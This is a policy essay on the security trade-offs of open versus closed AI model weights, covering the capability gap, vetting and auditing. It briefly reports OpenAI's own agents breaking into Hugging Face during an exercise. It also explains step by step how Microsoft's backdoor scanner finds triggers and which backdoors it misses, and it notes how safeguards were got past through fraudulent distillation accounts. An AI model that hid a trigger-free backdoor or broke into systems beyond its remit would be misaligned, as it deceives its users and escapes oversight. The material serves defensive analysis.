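The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends on when the developer publishes them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' cyber abilities and put the gap at four to seven months. On those figures, an open-weight match for Mythos Preview would have arrived between early August and early November 2026. A particular ability may spread sooner or later than the average gap suggests, and open models may do better on tests than in real attacks. Still, publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have added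 far more risk than publishing those of an equally capable model after several others were available.

A delay of a few months before open models catch up is useful if defenders use the time. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped OpenAI find two flaws in the Chrome browser that an attacker could have combined, and OpenAI says Google fixed the vulnerability after its researchers reported it. But an agency that updates its traffic signals once a year will still be exposed when the delay ends. The same delay would help much less against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine usually takes far longer than patching a browser.

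The gap between closed and open-weight models can also change. If distillation partly explains how quickly Chinese open-weight models catch up, better account checks would slow them down. That gives closed developers a reason beyond profit to fight fraud.

Kapoor and colleagues' method can also understate the danger if each developer compares its model only with the latest open one, because ten releases could each add a little risk but a great deal together. A baseline fixed for a year or two would be better because it would capture the combined increase.

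### Scanning open weights

Open weights allow a kind of inspection that customers of closed models cannot carry out. In 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing what triggers them or what they do. It works roughly like this:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally begin a conversation. A tampered model tends to respond with fragments of the data that an attacker used to create the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
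2. It picks out suspicious phrases from these fragments.
3. It puts each phrase into a prompt and measures the reaction. With a real trigger, the model concentrates on the phrase almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answers become much less varied.
4. It ranks the phrases by how likely they are to be triggers.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. Microsoft tested it on clean and deliberately tampered-with models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and reports that it worked well with few false alarms. Scanning takes fairly little compute because the model needs no further training.

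Microsoft's scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft says triggers that lead to varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. A backdoor that produces insecure code is the kind the ministry should fear most in its traffic-signal software. The scanner looks for triggers, so it would miss a loyalty that has none, such as a constant slight preference for one construction firm. The largest open-weight models are also many times the size of any that Microsoft tested.

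A clean scan should therefore reassure the official only a little, but a suspicious one would be a good reason to reject the model. She also needs an ordinary malware scan, since an attacker can hide malicious code in a model's files and have it run as soon as someone loads them. A closed developer could run Microsoft's scanner on its own weights, or let an auditor run it. Customers would then get some of the benefit of openness, as long as they trusted the auditor.

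### Broad access or universal testing

TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, believes security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. He has published his latest model. Demis Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to test every frontier model before release, including open ones.

Tang's view has some merit. A hospital that no developer has vetted, or a ministry in a country the US government distrusts, can use an open-weight model to find security flaws in its own systems. But attackers get the model on the same day, and they need only one unfixed flaw. Broad access helps defenders most where they can fix flaws quickly, which is much easier for web browsers than for power stations.

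The two positions are partly compatible. A developer could submit a model for testing and then publish its weights, and Tang and Hassabis would have to disagree only about a model that failed. Testing is more important before an open release because the developer cannot correct a mistake afterwards. The testers would also have to try the model with its safeguards trained away, since users will be able to remove them, so a model that passes as a closed service could still fail the tests for open release.

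Each man's position suits his company. Google sells access to closed models, and tests that slow open competitors could help it. Anthropic accuses Zhipu, among other companies, of distillation, in Zhipu's case through 273 fraudulent accounts used in rotation. According to Infobae, Anthropic also claims that Zhipu first targeted Fable's cyber abilities, found the defences too hard to beat and turned to an older Claude model. If that is true, a technological barrier did work against Tang's own company, at least for a while.

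### Delay, vetted researchers and legal protection

A developer can treat controlled access as temporary. Nine weeks passed between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5, which may have been too little time. Shortly before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Amazon's researchers got past one of the new safeguards within days.

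Governments can also ask for delays. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after a request from the Trump administration, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

A developer could offer a model as a service for six months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if it finds nothing serious. The delay would give up some of the speed that makes open models attractive, and the trial period would not reveal misuse that becomes possible only when people can retrain the model. But it would give defenders a head start and outside testers time to finish their work.

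Vetted access for researchers is useful but limited. Anthropic's Defense Access and Red Team Access are for people who want to use Claude to test other software. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. Red Team Access is open only to organisations. Testing Claude itself for a secret loyalty requires deeper access, which a developer could provide on its own premises, as it would for an auditor.

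Researchers who test a model's safeguards without an invitation risk being sued or losing their accounts, because their requests look like an attacker's and may break the terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, propose that developers promise not to take either step against researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. They want someone independent of the developer to help decide who qualifies. Otherwise, a developer could protect only the researchers whose findings it likes. The promise should not protect someone who finds a flaw in a safeguard and sells the information.

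### Who vets the developers

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use some of the most powerful hacking tools available, and both have interests of their own. OpenAI regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. OpenAI says that buying a contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak. That is the right rule, but outsiders cannot see whether large customers get an easier review.

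Anthropic's published criteria make its decisions easier to judge, except in the case of Project Glasswing's existing members. When Anthropic introduced the three tiers in October, it said these members would move into Specialized Access, the highest tier. New applicants for that tier must pass an in-depth review with the US government. The existing members may well deserve the access, but they include some of the world's largest technology companies, and a smaller competitor would want to know that they met the same standard.

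The US government's involvement adds a second opinion, but not a neutral one. A ministry in another country would have to ask Washington for permission to test its own infrastructure as thoroughly as possible. If the two countries are in a trade dispute, the ministry may wonder whether a refusal has anything to do with security.

Developers' own staff work with the unrestricted models without applying to these programmes. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to use hardware security keys, yet its own agents broke into Hugging Face during an exercise OpenAI had set up. A developer that demands background checks, controlled devices and restricted network connections from its customers should let an auditor confirm that it meets the same standards.

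The auditor could check the vetting at the same time. It could examine a random sample of approvals to see whether the developer had let in people it should have refused, and a sample of refusals to see whether it treats competitors, critics and foreigners fairly. The developer could also publish how many applications it receives and rejects, and let someone independent hear appeals. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can currently reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides the second application too.

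Even an approved ministry should not rely on its access lasting. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw that access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it may be slow to correct a mistake. The official could keep a scanned and tested open-weight model on the ministry's own machines as a reserve. It would probably be some months behind the best closed model, but nobody outside the ministry could switch it off.
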